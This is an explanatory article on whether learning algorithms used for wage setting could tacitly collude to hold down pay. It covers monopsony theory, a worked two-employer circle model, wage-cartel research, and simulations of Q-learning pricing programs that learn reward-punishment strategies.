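# Can learning algorithms tacitly coordinate to hold down wages?

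## Employer power over wages and what tacit collusion means

Algorithmic collusion occurs when competing firms let software set their prices and the prices settle above the competitive level, although nobody agreed to raise them. The idea emerged around 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), and became hotly debated in 2020, when the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues published simulations of it. Most research since then concerns firms that sell goods, but firms also use software to set pay. If programs that learn by trial and error can arrive at high prices without an agreement, they might also arrive at low wages.

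It is hard to say how many employers use software of this kind. Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* covered 500 vendors that sell AI products for managing workers and identified 20 whose products very likely use machine learning to generate pay. A more basic difficulty is that wages can be low for reasons other than coordination, so anyone looking for collusion has to know how low they would be without it.

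### How one employer can hold down pay

*Monopsony Power in Labor Markets* (Naidu and Dube, 2024) reports that if a firm cut pay by 10 percent, perhaps 20 to 30 percent of its workers would leave, even in big cities in rich countries. The share is often lower among women. In introductory textbooks, by contrast, an employer has no say over wages. The market sets a going rate for each skill, every firm pays it, and a firm that cut pay by 10 percent would eventually lose all its workers to competitors.

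Economists call this latitude monopsony power, meaning an employer's ability to pay workers less than they add to revenue without losing all of them. The word dates from 1933 and literally means a single buyer, but an employer with hundreds of rivals can have monopsony power too. Even a very large employer can have little of it if workers regard other jobs as close substitutes.

The usual measure of an employer's power over wages is the elasticity of labor supply to the firm, written η. It is the percentage change in a firm's workforce when the firm changes its wage by 1 percent and all other employers keep theirs the same. With an elasticity of 2, a firm that cuts pay by 10 percent loses about 20 percent of its workers. In a perfectly competitive labor market, the elasticity is infinite.

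A formula connects the elasticity to the wage, and Townsend gives a short derivation. Suppose each worker adds revenue *p* per hour, and the firm attracts *L(w)* workers when it pays everyone the wage *w*. Its profit is (*p* − *w*) × *L(w)*. A slightly higher wage brings in more workers, each worth *p* − *w* to the firm, but it also raises the pay of everyone already there. Profit peaks where the two effects cancel, which happens at

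wage = marginal revenue product × η / (1 + η)

where the marginal revenue product is the revenue that one more worker adds, here *p*.

If a worker adds $30 an hour and the firm faces an elasticity of 2, the formula gives a wage of $20. At that wage, a firm with 100 workers has no reason to offer a 1 percent raise, or 20 cents. The raise would cost $20 an hour for the existing staff. It would attract about two more workers, each bringing in roughly $10 an hour more than they earn, so the firm would gain only about what it spent. With an elasticity of 1 the wage would be $15, and with an elasticity of 10 it would be about $27.

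The $10 gap between product and pay is the markdown. Papers express it as a percentage in different ways, since it is a third of what the worker produces but half of what the worker earns. *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market* (Azar and Marinescu, 2024) divides it by the wage, so the markdown equals 1/η and is the percentage by which pay would rise if the employer's power vanished. The paper finds typical estimates between 15 and 50 percent on that scale. At a markdown of 50 percent, workers receive two-thirds of what they produce.

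*Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026), the most recent survey of the elasticity, reports a median estimate of 1.9 and a mean of 3.0 across 73 studies. Under the formula, those figures imply pay of about 66 and 75 percent of what workers add. The estimates depend a good deal on method, averaging about 2 in studies of wage changes that came from outside the firm, such as a change in policy, and about 4 in studies that infer the elasticity from swings in demand for the firm's product. In one comparison, the elasticity was between 1 and 2 in the short run and between 4 and 6 in the long run, since people need time to change jobs.

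Employers may not hold wages down as far as the formula would allow. Caldwell and colleagues distinguish having monopsony power from using it. A minimum wage can stop employers from using it, and so can workers' sense of fairness or the risk that underpaid staff will work less hard. The survey includes a rough check using national accounts. If every firm faced an elasticity of 3 and applied the formula, labor's share of national income could be as low as 47 percent. The actual share is well above that, so something besides the elasticity must be affecting pay.

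### Why the same skill earns different wages

If employers have some choice over pay, some can pay more than others. Naidu and Dube report that, in data linking workers to their firms, wages partly reflect how productive and profitable the employer is. They also describe a study of Oregon administrative records that followed similar workers who left the same firm for new employers with different pay levels. Where the new employer paid around 10 percent more, later quits were 20 to 30 percent lower. Workers do respond to pay, but far too weakly to drive the low-paying firms out of business.

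Part of the explanation is that many places have few employers for a given kind of work. In the standard model where a few large employers each decide how many people to hire, Azar and Marinescu show that a firm's markdown equals its share of employment divided by the market's labor supply elasticity. If that elasticity is 1, the markdown is 50 percent of the wage at a firm with half the jobs and 10 percent at a firm with a tenth of them.

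Looking for work also takes time and effort, and many vacancies circulate only by word of mouth. Workers want different things from a job, so a short commute, a predictable schedule or a decent supervisor can keep someone at a firm that pays less than another would. Caldwell and colleagues think these differing preferences are probably the main source of employer power, though they don't settle how much each source contributes.

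Tastes also matter because they can keep wages below the full value of what workers produce, even when employers compete. If all jobs were identical and employers competed by posting wages, two employers would be enough to push pay up to that value, because either could take the other's entire workforce by offering a cent more. When workers also care about other features of a job, the extra cent attracts almost nobody. Most simulations of wage-setting software start from a market where workers have such preferences.

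### Employer power, tacit collusion and agreement

All of the above can happen when each employer acts alone, and software can increase a single employer's power over wages. Kala (2025) studies this in ride-hailing, where an algorithm can learn from a worker's history of accepting and rejecting offers and tailor the next wage offer to it. A driver who accepts low offers may therefore keep getting them. This may well be objectionable, but the firm is using only its own power, so it isn't collusion.

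Tacit collusion requires rivals who hold back from competing with each other. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) follows the OECD in defining it as coordination that needs no explicit agreement and that competitors maintain "by recognizing their mutual interdependence". For example, two warehouses that hire from the same town could each fill the night shift by paying a dollar more. But each manager expects the other to match the raise within weeks, which would leave both with the same staff as before and a larger wage bill. Neither raises pay, and they never discuss it. In a more deliberate version, which economists call a reward-punishment strategy, a firm cooperates while its rival does and responds to a deviation with a period of tough competition.

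In an express agreement, employers communicate and commit themselves. *Colluding Against Workers* (Delabastita and Rubens, 2024) examined 227 Belgian coal firms between 1845 and 1913 and found that the cartel of 1897 lowered both wages and employment by 6 to 17 percent. Radboud University's summary of the study gives a drop of up to 25 percent compared with a hypothetical market with no collusion of any kind. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, describes modern employers who controlled over 90 percent of their labor market, conspired for two decades and paid multimillion-dollar settlements. The same article cites Adam Smith's eighteenth-century view that employers were everywhere in "a sort of tacit, but constant and uniform combination" to keep wages down.

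*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that antitrust law generally requires an agreement. Employers in two towns could therefore pay the same low wage, lawfully in one and illegally in the other because they conspired. It is unsettled who should be liable when no human intended to collude.

When one employer cuts pay, some of its workers move to a rival and others stop working or leave the local market. If all the employers cut pay together, moving to a rival no longer helps, so employers risk losing only the workers who would stop working or leave the market. In the earlier example of a worker who adds $30 an hour, an employer acting alone faces an elasticity of 2 and pays $20. If half of that elasticity comes from people who would switch to the rival, employers acting together face an elasticity of only 1, and the same formula gives $15.

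Researchers cannot tell from the wage alone which of these situations produced it, and Delabastita and Rubens point out that studies of employer power usually assume that employers act independently. Sharma (2024), in *Collusion Among Employers in India*, proposes telling them apart by tracking employment at competing firms when one firm's orders surge. If the competitors were acting independently, they lose workers to the growing firm. If they had been colluding and the surge ends the collusion, their employment rises because the collusion had been holding it down.

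Employers may not watch each other closely enough for tacit collusion to be common. The evidence Caldwell and colleagues collect is mixed. An early study found that hospitals responded when nearby hospitals for US veterans raised nurses' pay. A later one found that when large low-wage employers adopted voluntary wage floors, other employers in the same areas did not change their wages. Software that checks rivals' posted wages every day might provide the monitoring that human managers seem to lack, but this is conjecture.

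### The competitive wage, the collusive wage and the collusion index

Simulation studies judge outcomes against two benchmark wages. The competitive wage, or Nash wage, is the one at which no employer gains by changing its own offer while rivals keep theirs. The collusive wage maximizes the employers' joint profit. In the example, the competitive wage is $20 and the collusive wage is $15. Even at the competitive wage, workers receive $10 less than their full product.

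The collusion index says how far an outcome has moved from the first benchmark toward the second. For wages it is

(competitive wage − observed wage) / (competitive wage − collusive wage)

and for profits

(observed profit − competitive profit) / (collusive profit − competitive profit).

Both indices equal 0 under competition and 1 under full collusion, but they can differ quite a lot in between. If the two employers in the example settle on $17.50, the wage index is 0.5. With a market elasticity of 1, total employment is proportional to the wage, so joint profit is proportional to (30 − *w*) × *w*. This is 200 at the competitive wage, 218.75 at $17.50 and 225 at the collusive wage, which gives a profit index of 0.75. Because profit is nearly flat close to its peak, the last steps toward full collusion cost workers much more than they earn employers. A high profit index therefore does not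 measure how much pay workers have lost.

In the example, workers paid $17.50 earn $12.50 less than the value they add. Of that gap, $10 comes from the power each employer has on its own, and $2.50 comes from the move away from competition.

*Implications of algorithmic wage setting on online labor platforms* (Dawid, Harting and Neugart, 2023) applies the same benchmarks to a simulated market with two employers. With the main settings, the competitive wage is 19.6 and the collusive wage is 5.2, so collusion could cut wages by nearly three quarters. The model can also give each worker such a strong preference for one firm's tasks that they would not work for the other at the wages on offer. Each firm is then a monopsonist over its own pool of workers. In that case the two benchmarks are equal, the index has no meaning, and wages are low without collusion.

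Computing the index requires knowing the firms' costs and how workers or customers respond, which the designer of a simulation knows but an outside observer of a real market usually does not. The index also measures an outcome, which may have an innocent cause. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) presents a model of two sellers whose software estimates demand from past data and maximizes immediate profit, with no way to punish or reward a rival. Prices still climb to collusive levels from time to time before price-cutting brings them back down. The model is about prices, but a high index for wages likewise does not establish that the firms, or their programs, were following a collusive strategy.

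### What a learning agent does

A learning agent, in this literature, is a program that repeatedly picks a price or a wage, observes the resulting profit, and adjusts how it will choose next time. It usually observes only the profit from the wage it tried, so it has to spend some periods experimenting with wages that may yield low profits. Some agents also take the current situation into account, such as the wages both firms posted in the last period. The best-known method of this type is Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run payoff of each action in each situation.

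In the simulations of Dawid and colleagues, each program starts by posting random wages and gradually relies more on its estimates. It receives its own firm's profit and any wages the platform makes public. These include the rival's wage on a platform like Amazon Mechanical Turk, where employers post take-it-or-leave-it offers, but not on a platform where workers bid for jobs. Nobody tells the program to cooperate with the other firm or that another firm exists.

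A fixed rule, by contrast, does not change in response to profit. If an employer instructs its software to pay 2 percent more than the lowest wage posted nearby, the software will do so until somebody rewrites the instruction. Still, Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports findings that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices. Ordinary cartels can use them too. Bichler and colleagues mention online poster sellers in Britain who used simple pricing software to coordinate their prices on Amazon.

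A vendor's recommendation tool suggests a pay rate, often from market data, and a manager accepts or overrides it. The tool may contain a learning algorithm or just a table of averages. Its effect on competition depends on how many rivals use it and whose data goes into it. Learning agents that end up at a low wage get there separately, each by reacting to its own results, whereas employers who take advice from the same vendor are already connected before any of them posts a wage. A court can ask what those employers agreed to when they signed up.

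## Theory: when employers can keep wages low without an agreement

Employers who never communicate can hold wages down only if each of them would lose by raising pay. Whether an employer would lose depends on how many workers a raise attracts, how soon rivals respond and how much the employer cares about later profits. Dawid and colleagues test their learning programs in a market simple enough to work this out by hand.

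### Two employers on a circle

In the model, 104 workers are evenly spaced around a circle, with two firms at opposite points on it. The farther a worker is from a firm, the less the worker likes its tasks. Each place of distance lowers the job's value to the worker by an amount *e*, which is 0.2 in the main version, so for a worker on the far side of the circle, 52 places away, the job is worth 10.4 less than its wage. Workers choose whichever job is worth more to them, and stay at home if neither is worth more than zero. Each worker adds 30 to the revenue of whichever firm hires them.

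If the firms pay the same, each attracts the 52 workers nearest to it. If one pays more, it also wins over some workers from the middle. With *N* workers in total, labor supply to firm *i* is

(wi − wj) / e + N / 2

which here comes to 5 × (wi − wj) + 52. Every extra 1 in pay brings in five workers from the rival.

A firm earns 30 minus the wage on each worker. As before, profit peaks where a small raise brings in as much as it costs, which here means that 5 × (30 − wi) equals the firm's workforce. Solving for wi gives the firm's best wage for any wage its rival pays:

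wi = 9.8 + wj / 2

If both firms follow this rule, they end up paying 19.6, the competitive wage. Each firm then earns 10.4 per worker on 52 workers, or 540.8 per period. At that wage, the elasticity of labor supply to each firm is about 1.9, which happens to match the median estimate in the survey by Caldwell and colleagues.

If both firms cut pay together, nobody switches, because the two wages stay equal. Each firm keeps its 52 workers as long as those halfway between the firms, 26 places from either, still prefer working to staying at home. To those workers, the job is worth 5.2 less than its wage, so the wage can fall to 5.2. If both firms cut it by a further 1, each would lose ten workers, who each bring in a profit of almost 25, and would save only 1 on each worker who stayed. The collusive wage is therefore 5.2, and each firm earns 24.8 × 52 = 1,289.6.

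All 104 workers keep their jobs at the same firms when the wage falls from 19.6 to 5.2. Each worker loses 14.4, for a total of 1,497.6, and the firms' joint profit rises by the same amount, so collusion here is purely a transfer from workers to employers.

In the textbook monopsony case, lower pay also drives some people out of work. In the previous section's example, the fall from $20 to $15 cuts employment by a quarter. Employers' joint profit rises by 25 units, while workers lose 87.5, if a worker's benefit from a job is the wage minus the lowest pay they would have accepted. Real markets probably look more like the textbook case. Sharma estimates that if India's garment manufacturers stopped colluding, the average garment worker's wage would rise by about 10 percent and employment in the industry by about 17 percent. About a fifth of the additional workers would come from unemployment.

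The circle model also exaggerates how far pay could fall, because it assumes that staying at home is worth nothing to workers. If it were worth 10, the collusive wage would be 15.2, while the competitive wage would still be 19.6.

### What stops a firm from raising pay

With both firms paying 5.2, either could earn more for a while by raising its wage. By the rule above, its best wage would be 9.8 + 2.6 = 12.4. It would then employ 88 workers, make 17.6 on each and earn 1,548.8, which is 259.2 more than before. Its rival would be left with 16 workers.

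If the firms met only once, the first firm would raise its wage. But suppose the rival sees the raise and pays 19.6 in every later period. The first firm can then do no better than pay 19.6 as well, and its profit drops to 540.8. The threat is credible because once both firms pay 19.6, neither gains by changing its wage alone.

Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a firm puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. A firm with a δ of 0.9 treats 100 next period as worth 90 now. Holding back is at least as good as raising pay if

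1,289.6 / (1 − δ) ≥ 1,548.8 + 540.8 × δ / (1 − δ)

The left side is the value of earning the collusive profit forever, and the right side is the value of one period of higher profit followed by competition. Rearranging gives δ ≥ 259.2 / 1,008, or about 0.26. A firm that sets pay once a year and discounts the future at 10 percent a year has a δ of about 0.9, well above this minimum.

A shorter punishment would also work. If the firms competed for one period and then went back to 5.2, the required δ would be about 0.35. Sharma infers from the Indian data that the employers use this kind of punishment, responding to a deviation with six months of ordinary competition.

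Smaller pay cuts are easier to sustain than large ones. If both firms hold pay *g* below the competitive wage, a firm that raises its wage gains 1.25*g*² in the first period but loses 52*g* in each later period of competition. At a wage 2 below the competitive one, it could gain 5 once and would then lose 104 every period. Employers that could not sustain a wage of 5.2 might therefore still sustain one of 17.6.

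The table shows how the results change with the strength of workers' tastes and the number of employers. In the last row, four employers are spaced evenly around the same circle.

| Market | Competitive wage | Collusive wage | Lowest δ that sustains collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two employers, e = 0.1 | 24.8 | 2.6 | 0.43 |
| Two employers, e = 0.2 | 19.6 | 5.2 | 0.26 |
| Two employers, e = 0.3 | 14.4 | 7.8 | 0.10 |
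| Four employers, e = 0.2 | 24.8 | 2.6 | 0.65 |

Stronger tastes make collusion easier to sustain, because a raise attracts fewer workers. They also reduce what firms gain from colluding, since each firm already pays little on its own. More employers make collusion harder. Under collusion, a firm with three rivals on the circle has only 26 workers, but it would have about 94 if it raised its wage to 11.1. It therefore has far more to gain from raising its wage than a firm with only one rival does.

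If δ is above the required level, collusion can last once it exists, but two firms won't necessarily start colluding. Paying 19.6 forever is also stable, as are many wages between 5.2 and 19.6. A firm that drops to 5.2 while its rival still pays 19.6 loses its entire workforce, so it would need some confidence that the rival will follow.

Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, studied this problem in laboratory games where both collusion and competition were stable. A model based on players' uncertainty about one another, which came partly from the payoffs and partly from the number of players, predicted well when tacit collusion would succeed. The model stopped predicting the outcome when the experimenters gave players an explicit way to coordinate. Patience and payoffs alone therefore don't determine whether players collude, because a chance to talk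 can change the result even when the incentives stay the same.

Employers can partly replace communication by settling on an obvious number. Sharma argues that large Indian garment makers use the legal minimum wage this way. Members of the industry's associations pay exactly the minimum to 43 percent of their workers, compared with 15 percent at other firms. When export prices rose modestly, members passed up the extra business and kept paying the minimum wage, while other firms raised pay and hired. The associations also seem to enforce the norm. In the city of Tirupur, probationary members who paid more than the minimum were 38 percentage points less likely to become permanent members, from a baseline of 75 percent. The Indian firms are therefore more organized than the two firms on the circle, which have no association to enforce a wage.

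### Is it easier with wages than with prices?

With the signs reversed, the repeated-game argument is the standard account of how two sellers keep prices high, so nothing in it is specific to labor. But the law professors Masur and Posner argue in *Horizontal Collusion and Parallel Wage Setting in Labor Markets* that several features of employment make coordination more stable among employers than among sellers.

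In theory, employers can keep wages low without an agreement partly because changing jobs is hard. Workers have to search while doing their current job, and much of what they have learned about one employer is of no use to the next. New employers may also suspect that anyone whose old firm let them go was not very good. An employer therefore has to offer a large raise to win a rival's workers, whereas a seller can win a rival's customers with a small discount, so employers have less reason to try.

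Masur and Posner see two complications. If workers rarely move, a rival can't easily retaliate by poaching them back. Employers who already compete weakly also gain less from conspiring. The table shows this second effect: the gap between the competitive and collusive wages shrinks as tastes grow stronger. They conclude that the overall effect of switching costs is complex and varies from market to market.

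Their next argument is that workers often resent a colleague who earns more for the same work, whereas customers rarely care what other customers paid. Masur and Posner describe a firm with 50 employees earning $100,000 each that wants to hire ten more from a competitor. It has to offer them $110,000, and under the pay-equity norm it must then raise everyone else to $110,000 too. Hiring the ten adds $1.6 million a year to payroll, or $160,000 per new worker.

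The circle model gives a rough estimate of this effect. It assumes that a firm pays all its workers the same, which is why raising pay from 5.2 to 12.4 raised profit by only 259.2. If the firm could instead keep its own 52 workers at 5.2 and offer 15.6 to the rival's workers alone, it would win practically all of them, and its profit would rise by 748.8. If the punishment stayed the same, the required δ would rise from 0.26 to 0.50. The norm against unequal pay therefore makes a collusive wage easier to sustain. By the same logic, software that tailors pay to each worker, like the ride-hailing system discussed earlier, could make tacit collusion harder to sustain even as it increases each employer's own power.

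Wages also go up more easily than they come down. Workers strongly object to cuts in their nominal pay, so an employer that raises wages to poach staff has to keep paying the higher wages even after a rival matches them. A seller that cuts prices, by contrast, can end the discount next week. Masur and Posner think this difference makes employers wary of starting a wage war. They acknowledge that the rival has the same reason to hesitate before retaliating, but argue that the high stakes on both sides still favor stability.

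The difficulty of cutting pay, however, makes it harder for employers to start colluding. In the model, firms drop from the competitive wage to a much lower one, but real firms can't simply do that. They could get there slowly by giving raises that fall short of inflation or productivity growth, so tacit collusion might look like years of small raises.

Finally, an employer can't gain much from any single hire, whereas a seller in a cartel may be tempted to cheat to win one huge order, especially if it comes with a long contract.

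Masur and Posner's main example, which draws on research by Ryan Boone, is the pay of junior lawyers at large American law firms. These firms pay nearly identical salaries in New York, Chicago and Houston, although living costs differ widely. For years they openly followed a scale set by the firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, and they typically fixed wages at an annual industry conference. The salaries are still identical, although there is no evidence that the explicit collusion continues. In 2000, a firm in Northern California raised pay during the technology boom, and every other major firm matched it after a short delay. Starting salaries rose from $125,000 in 2001 to $205,000 in 2021, or about 2.5 percent a year, while billing rates and profits grew much faster.

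Firms that compete hard for the same graduates would also match each other's raises, so the matching in 2000 is weak evidence of coordination by itself. Identical pay in cities with such different costs is harder to explain by competition. These firms inherited their common wage from a period of open agreement, so we can learn little from the example about how employers who had never colluded could arrive at one.

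Masur and Posner call their view tentative, but they would make it easier for workers to get allegations of wage collusion into court. They would also consider liability for some tacit coordination, for instance where employers have a history of acting in unison and punishing those who deviate.

### What makes coordination harder for employers

The circle model leaves out many obstacles that employers would face. Its firms see each other's wages perfectly, but many real employers do not. Employers have to tell applicants roughly what a job pays, but they can keep raises and bonuses for existing staff confidential, and they often forbid workers from discussing pay. A firm that loses three nurses in a month may not know whether a rival paid them more or whether they moved for family reasons. If the firm retaliates every time people leave, it will start wage wars by accident, but if it never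 retaliates, rivals can poach its staff freely.

Secrecy also weakens the pay-equity norm, because workers can't demand what a colleague earns if they don't know what it is. Masur and Posner think this is the only feature on their list that clearly favors competition.

Jobs also differ in more than pay. An employer can keep its posted wage at the common level and compete with better shifts, more interesting work or a one-time signing bonus. Rivals would have to coordinate on the whole package to prevent this. Workers differ too, so employers would need a common view of what each level of skill and experience should earn. Law firms avoid this problem by paying everyone with the same seniority the same salary, which lets a rival monitor an entire firm by learning one pay scale, but few other workplaces have such simple pay.

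Many employers review pay only once a year, which gives a firm that raises wages longer to benefit before its rival responds. In the circle model, however, if both firms discount at 10 percent a year, a raise from 5.2 would be unprofitable even if the rival took as long as 12 years to respond. Workers also take time to move, so the advantage builds up slowly. The greater difficulty may be that firms with so few pay decisions have little chance to learn how their rivals react. A program that resets wages every hour would have thousands of chances a year.

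The number of employers is probably the more serious obstacle. With four firms on the circle, the required δ is 0.65, which patient firms could still meet if they noticed every deviation. But each firm has to watch three rivals and trust them all not to raise wages. In a city with dozens of restaurants hiring cooks, no owner could count on that, so each restaurant has only its own power over pay, if it has any.

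### Who gains when everyone can see pay

If hidden pay obstructs collusion, making pay public might help employers collude. Masur and Posner worry that transparency laws and salary websites such as Glassdoor could lower wages by showing employers what their rivals pay. Dawid and colleagues note that, on online labor platforms, standard theory predicts more collusion when employers post wages publicly than when workers bid privately for jobs. In their own simulations, however, the platform's design made little difference.

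Workers use the same information. Someone who learns that the hospital across town pays $4 an hour more can apply there or ask for a raise. The more workers do this, the more an employer would gain by paying above a collusive wage.

*Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2019) models a market where firms and workers match repeatedly. When all past wages are public and everyone is patient, almost any division of the gains is stable. Employers can take nearly everything if each refrains from poaching to avoid a "salary war" the next day. Workers can also take nearly everything. In that case, they turn down tempting offers from firms that try to undercut the common wage, because accepting one would end high pay for all of them.

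Both schemes fail when only the employer and the worker know the wage. A firm and the workers it wants to hire can privately agree on terms that benefit them all, and nobody else can punish a deal they didn't see. An outcome is stable only if no firm and group of workers could do better by making their own deal, and in stable outcomes each worker is paid roughly what the last worker hired adds to output.

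Whether workers would prefer public wages therefore depends on how quickly the value of an additional worker falls as firms hire more people. Suppose the first nurse a hospital hires is worth $50 an hour to it and the last one $48. With private wages, competition pushes pay close to $48, so nurses have little to gain from transparency and a lot to lose if hospitals use it to collude. If the last nurse is worth only $10, private wages will be around $10, and nurses could gain a great deal by holding out together for more. Ali and Liu thus expect transparency to help employers when workers are scarce and to help workers when there are plenty of them.

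The theory describes which outcomes could be stable, but not whether employers or workers would manage to coordinate. Two hospitals in a town would presumably find it easier than two thousand nurses. Secrecy may also matter less than the model implies when there are very few employers. On the circle, a firm that went from 52 workers to 16 overnight could infer that its rival had raised wages without seeing the rival's payroll.

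Public pay can also lower wages without coordination among employers. Microeconomic Insights' *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* describes a worker who asks for a raise, perhaps with an outside offer. If pay is secret, the firm may agree for fear of losing the worker, but if pay is public, it can reply that everyone else would want the same raise and that it can't afford that. Workers expect this answer and ask for less. A fall in wages after a transparency law would therefore not by itself show collusion, since each employer could be bargaining harder on its own. Masur and Posner cite research on a hiring platform where employers shared salary information and wages did not fall.

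### Cartels that commit to a wage ceiling

All the firms in the circle model collude. In most real markets, some employers would stay out, and Gottfries and Jarosch (2025) study this case in *Wage Fixing*. In their model, large employers compete by posting wages, and workers need time to find jobs. Some of the employers form a cartel and commit to a maximum wage.

The ceiling also lowers pay outside the cartel. Once the members stop bidding for workers, other employers face less competition and can pay less. But cheaper labor encourages these employers to expand, partly by hiring the cartel's workers, whom the members must then pay to replace. This cost rises as the members push pay down further, so the outsiders' hiring limits how low the ceiling can go.

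A cartel therefore does most harm when outsiders can't or won't expand. Gottfries and Jarosch list several such situations. There may be few outsiders. Each additional worker may be worth much less to them than the last, or may be useless without more machinery and materials, which haven't become any cheaper. If outsiders keep the savings from lower wages instead of cutting their prices, they won't sell more and won't need many more workers. And when unemployment is high, they can hire the unemployed instead of the cartel's workers.

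Cartel members have a reason to leave, because outsiders benefit from low wages without having to respect the ceiling. One member's departure would hardly affect pay in a market with many small employers, but in a market with a few large ones it would noticeably increase competition for workers and reduce everyone's profits, including those of the member that left. This gives large employers a reason to stay and makes concentrated markets more prone to wage fixing. Outsiders who know about the scheme are also unlikely to report it, since they profit from it.

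In a version of the model that resembles the US poultry industry, collusion lowers wages by an estimated 2 to 3 percent overall, compared with 73 percent on the circle. The effect is smaller mostly because this version includes outside employers and gives workers realistic alternatives. With unemployment at 10 percent instead of 6, the loss rises from just over 2 percent to about 6 percent.

Agreements not to hire each other's workers do more damage. In *No-Poach Agreements*, Gottfries and Jarosch (2026) find that if two of ten employers in a local market make such an agreement, wages across the market fall by almost 5 percent. People often get raises by moving to a better-paying employer, and the agreement blocks some of those moves. A program that only sets wages can't directly block these moves, because it doesn't decide whom the firm recruits.

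Both of these results assume an explicit cartel, whose members know who belongs to it and have committed to the same wage ceiling. In the circle model and in Ali and Liu's market, the threat of a salary war is enough to keep wages low without a commitment or a meeting. In *Asymmetric market power and wage suppression* (Blumkin and Lagziel, 2024), wages stay low even without that threat. Two identical firms first decide how many workers to reach through advertising or screening, then compete on pay. One firm reaches as many workers as it can, and the other chooses to reach a much smaller share. Some workers therefore hear from only one employer, which weakens competition and holds wages down.

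Gottfries and Jarosch also offer a formula for measuring the harm a cartel does. It combines employment inside and outside the cartel with readily available information about the industry, so an investigator wouldn't need each firm's confidential records or a full model of the market. The investigator must still know which employers belonged to the cartel. In the poultry case, an indictment named the firms, but there would be no such list if programs had separately learned to pay less.

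## Simulations of algorithms that learn to set prices

For many learning programs, economists can't work out mathematically whether two of them would start to collude, so they let the programs compete in simulated markets and record what happens. In nearly all of these simulations, the programs are sellers, so the results are evidence about prices and not yet about wages.

### How Q-learning works

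Most of the simulations use Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each price it can charge. The cell Q(s, a) holds the estimated present and future profit from charging price *a* in state *s*. The state is usually the two firms' prices in the last period.

After each period, the program updates a single cell, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

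new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the firm has just earned, s′ is the state it has moved to, and δ is the discount factor, as before. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in the row for s′, which represents how well the firm can expect to do from there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves toward the new evidence in the brackets.

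Suppose two sellers both charge 1.78 and each earns 0.323 per period. With a δ of 0.95, earning that forever is worth 0.323 / 0.05 = 6.46, and suppose the table holds this value for staying at 1.78. Its estimate for cutting the price to 1.62 is slightly higher, at 6.48, so the program cuts. It wins customers and earns 0.355. But in the state that follows a cut, the best estimate is only 6.20, because earlier cuts led to price wars. With an α of 0.15, the update is

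0.85 × 6.48 + 0.15 × (0.355 + 0.95 × 6.20) = 6.44

This is below 6.46, so the next time both firms charge 1.78, the program will keep its price the same. The price war affects the table only by lowering later profits.

The program experiments by picking a price at random with probability ε, and otherwise picks the price with the highest estimate. Most studies let ε shrink over time according to ε = e^(−βt), where *t* counts the periods and a larger β means experimentation ends sooner.

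A single program that uses Q-learning in a stable environment finds the best strategy under fairly general conditions. Two programs that learn at the same time have no such guarantee, because each changes the other's environment as it learns.

### Calvano's experiment

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two Q-learning programs that each sell their own version of a product that costs 1 to make. More customers buy the cheaper version, but some still buy the more expensive one, much as workers on the circle don't all move to the firm that pays more. The competitive price is about 1.47, and joint profit is highest when both charge about 1.93. Each program can choose among 15 prices, from just below 1.47 to just above 1.93. It remembers only the two prices from the last period, so its table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

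The experimenters tried 10,000 combinations of α and β, with 1,000 sessions for each. They treated a session as finished when neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. Sessions in the middle of the range took 850,000 periods on average to finish. The collusion index for profits was then between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the settings, and 0.85 for the combination they examined most closely. With that combination, both programs settled on the same constant price in only a little over a quarter of sessions. In the rest, they charged different prices, cycled through prices, or both.

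Calvano and colleagues tested whether the programs were colluding by removing the conditions that collusion needs. Programs without memory, which can't respond to a price cut, earned only slightly more than competitive firms would have on the same price grid. Programs that gave less weight to future profits also earned less. At a δ of 0.35 the index fell to 0.16, and rounding the competitive price up to the nearest price on the grid could account for most of that.

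Once the programs had settled, the experimenters also forced one to undercut the other for a single period, then let both go back to the rules they had learned. In the sessions where both had been charging 1.78, the other program then dropped its price 13 percent, to about 1.54, whether the forced cut had been large or small. The program that had been forced to cut went to roughly the same price. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The program forced to cut lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit on average, and across all sessions more than 95 percent of such cuts lost money.

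When the forced price cut was small, both programs set even lower prices in the next period before prices recovered. This is hard to explain without punishment, because prices that were merely drifting back to a resting point would have started rising at once.

The programs had thus learned a reward-punishment strategy, though a more forgiving one than the permanent return to competition in the circle model. Permanent punishment never appeared in the experiment. A program that tries out different prices will eventually cut its price by accident, and if punishment were permanent, the first accident would end the high prices.

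Timo Klein's 2021 study also found collusion between Q-learning programs, in a market where two firms take turns setting prices. Each firm keeps its price for two periods and responds only to the rival's current price. Calvano and colleagues doubt that taking turns is a neutral assumption, because having to hold a price may make it easier for firms to coordinate, and real software can change prices at any moment.

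### Punishment or incomplete learning

Critics agree that the simulated prices are high but dispute the reason. A program that keeps its price up because cuts bring retaliation is serving its owner well. But if it does so because it never properly learned what a cut would earn, the owner is losing money and has a reason to switch to better software. An early simulation by Waltman and Kaymak (2008) gave reason to suspect poor learning. Its programs restricted output, which raises prices, and did so even more when they had no memory and ignored the future, conditions under which collusion makes no sense.

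Learning can go wrong when a program explores too little. Suppose a program tries a low price only a few times, early on, and its rival happens to be charging low prices at those times. The program then underestimates the profit from the low price. As it experiments less, it stops trying that price, so the estimate stays wrong. According to Bichler and colleagues, Abada and coauthors found no collusion among Q-learning programs that explored enough.

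A researcher can check for this kind of error by freezing one program's final strategy, calculating the best response to it, and comparing that with what the other program does. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, both programs were playing best responses to each other in about half the sessions, and their average loss from imperfect play was only 0.2 percent. The index also tended to rise with exploration, up to a point. Too little exploration therefore seems a poor explanation of their result, even if it explains high prices elsewhere.

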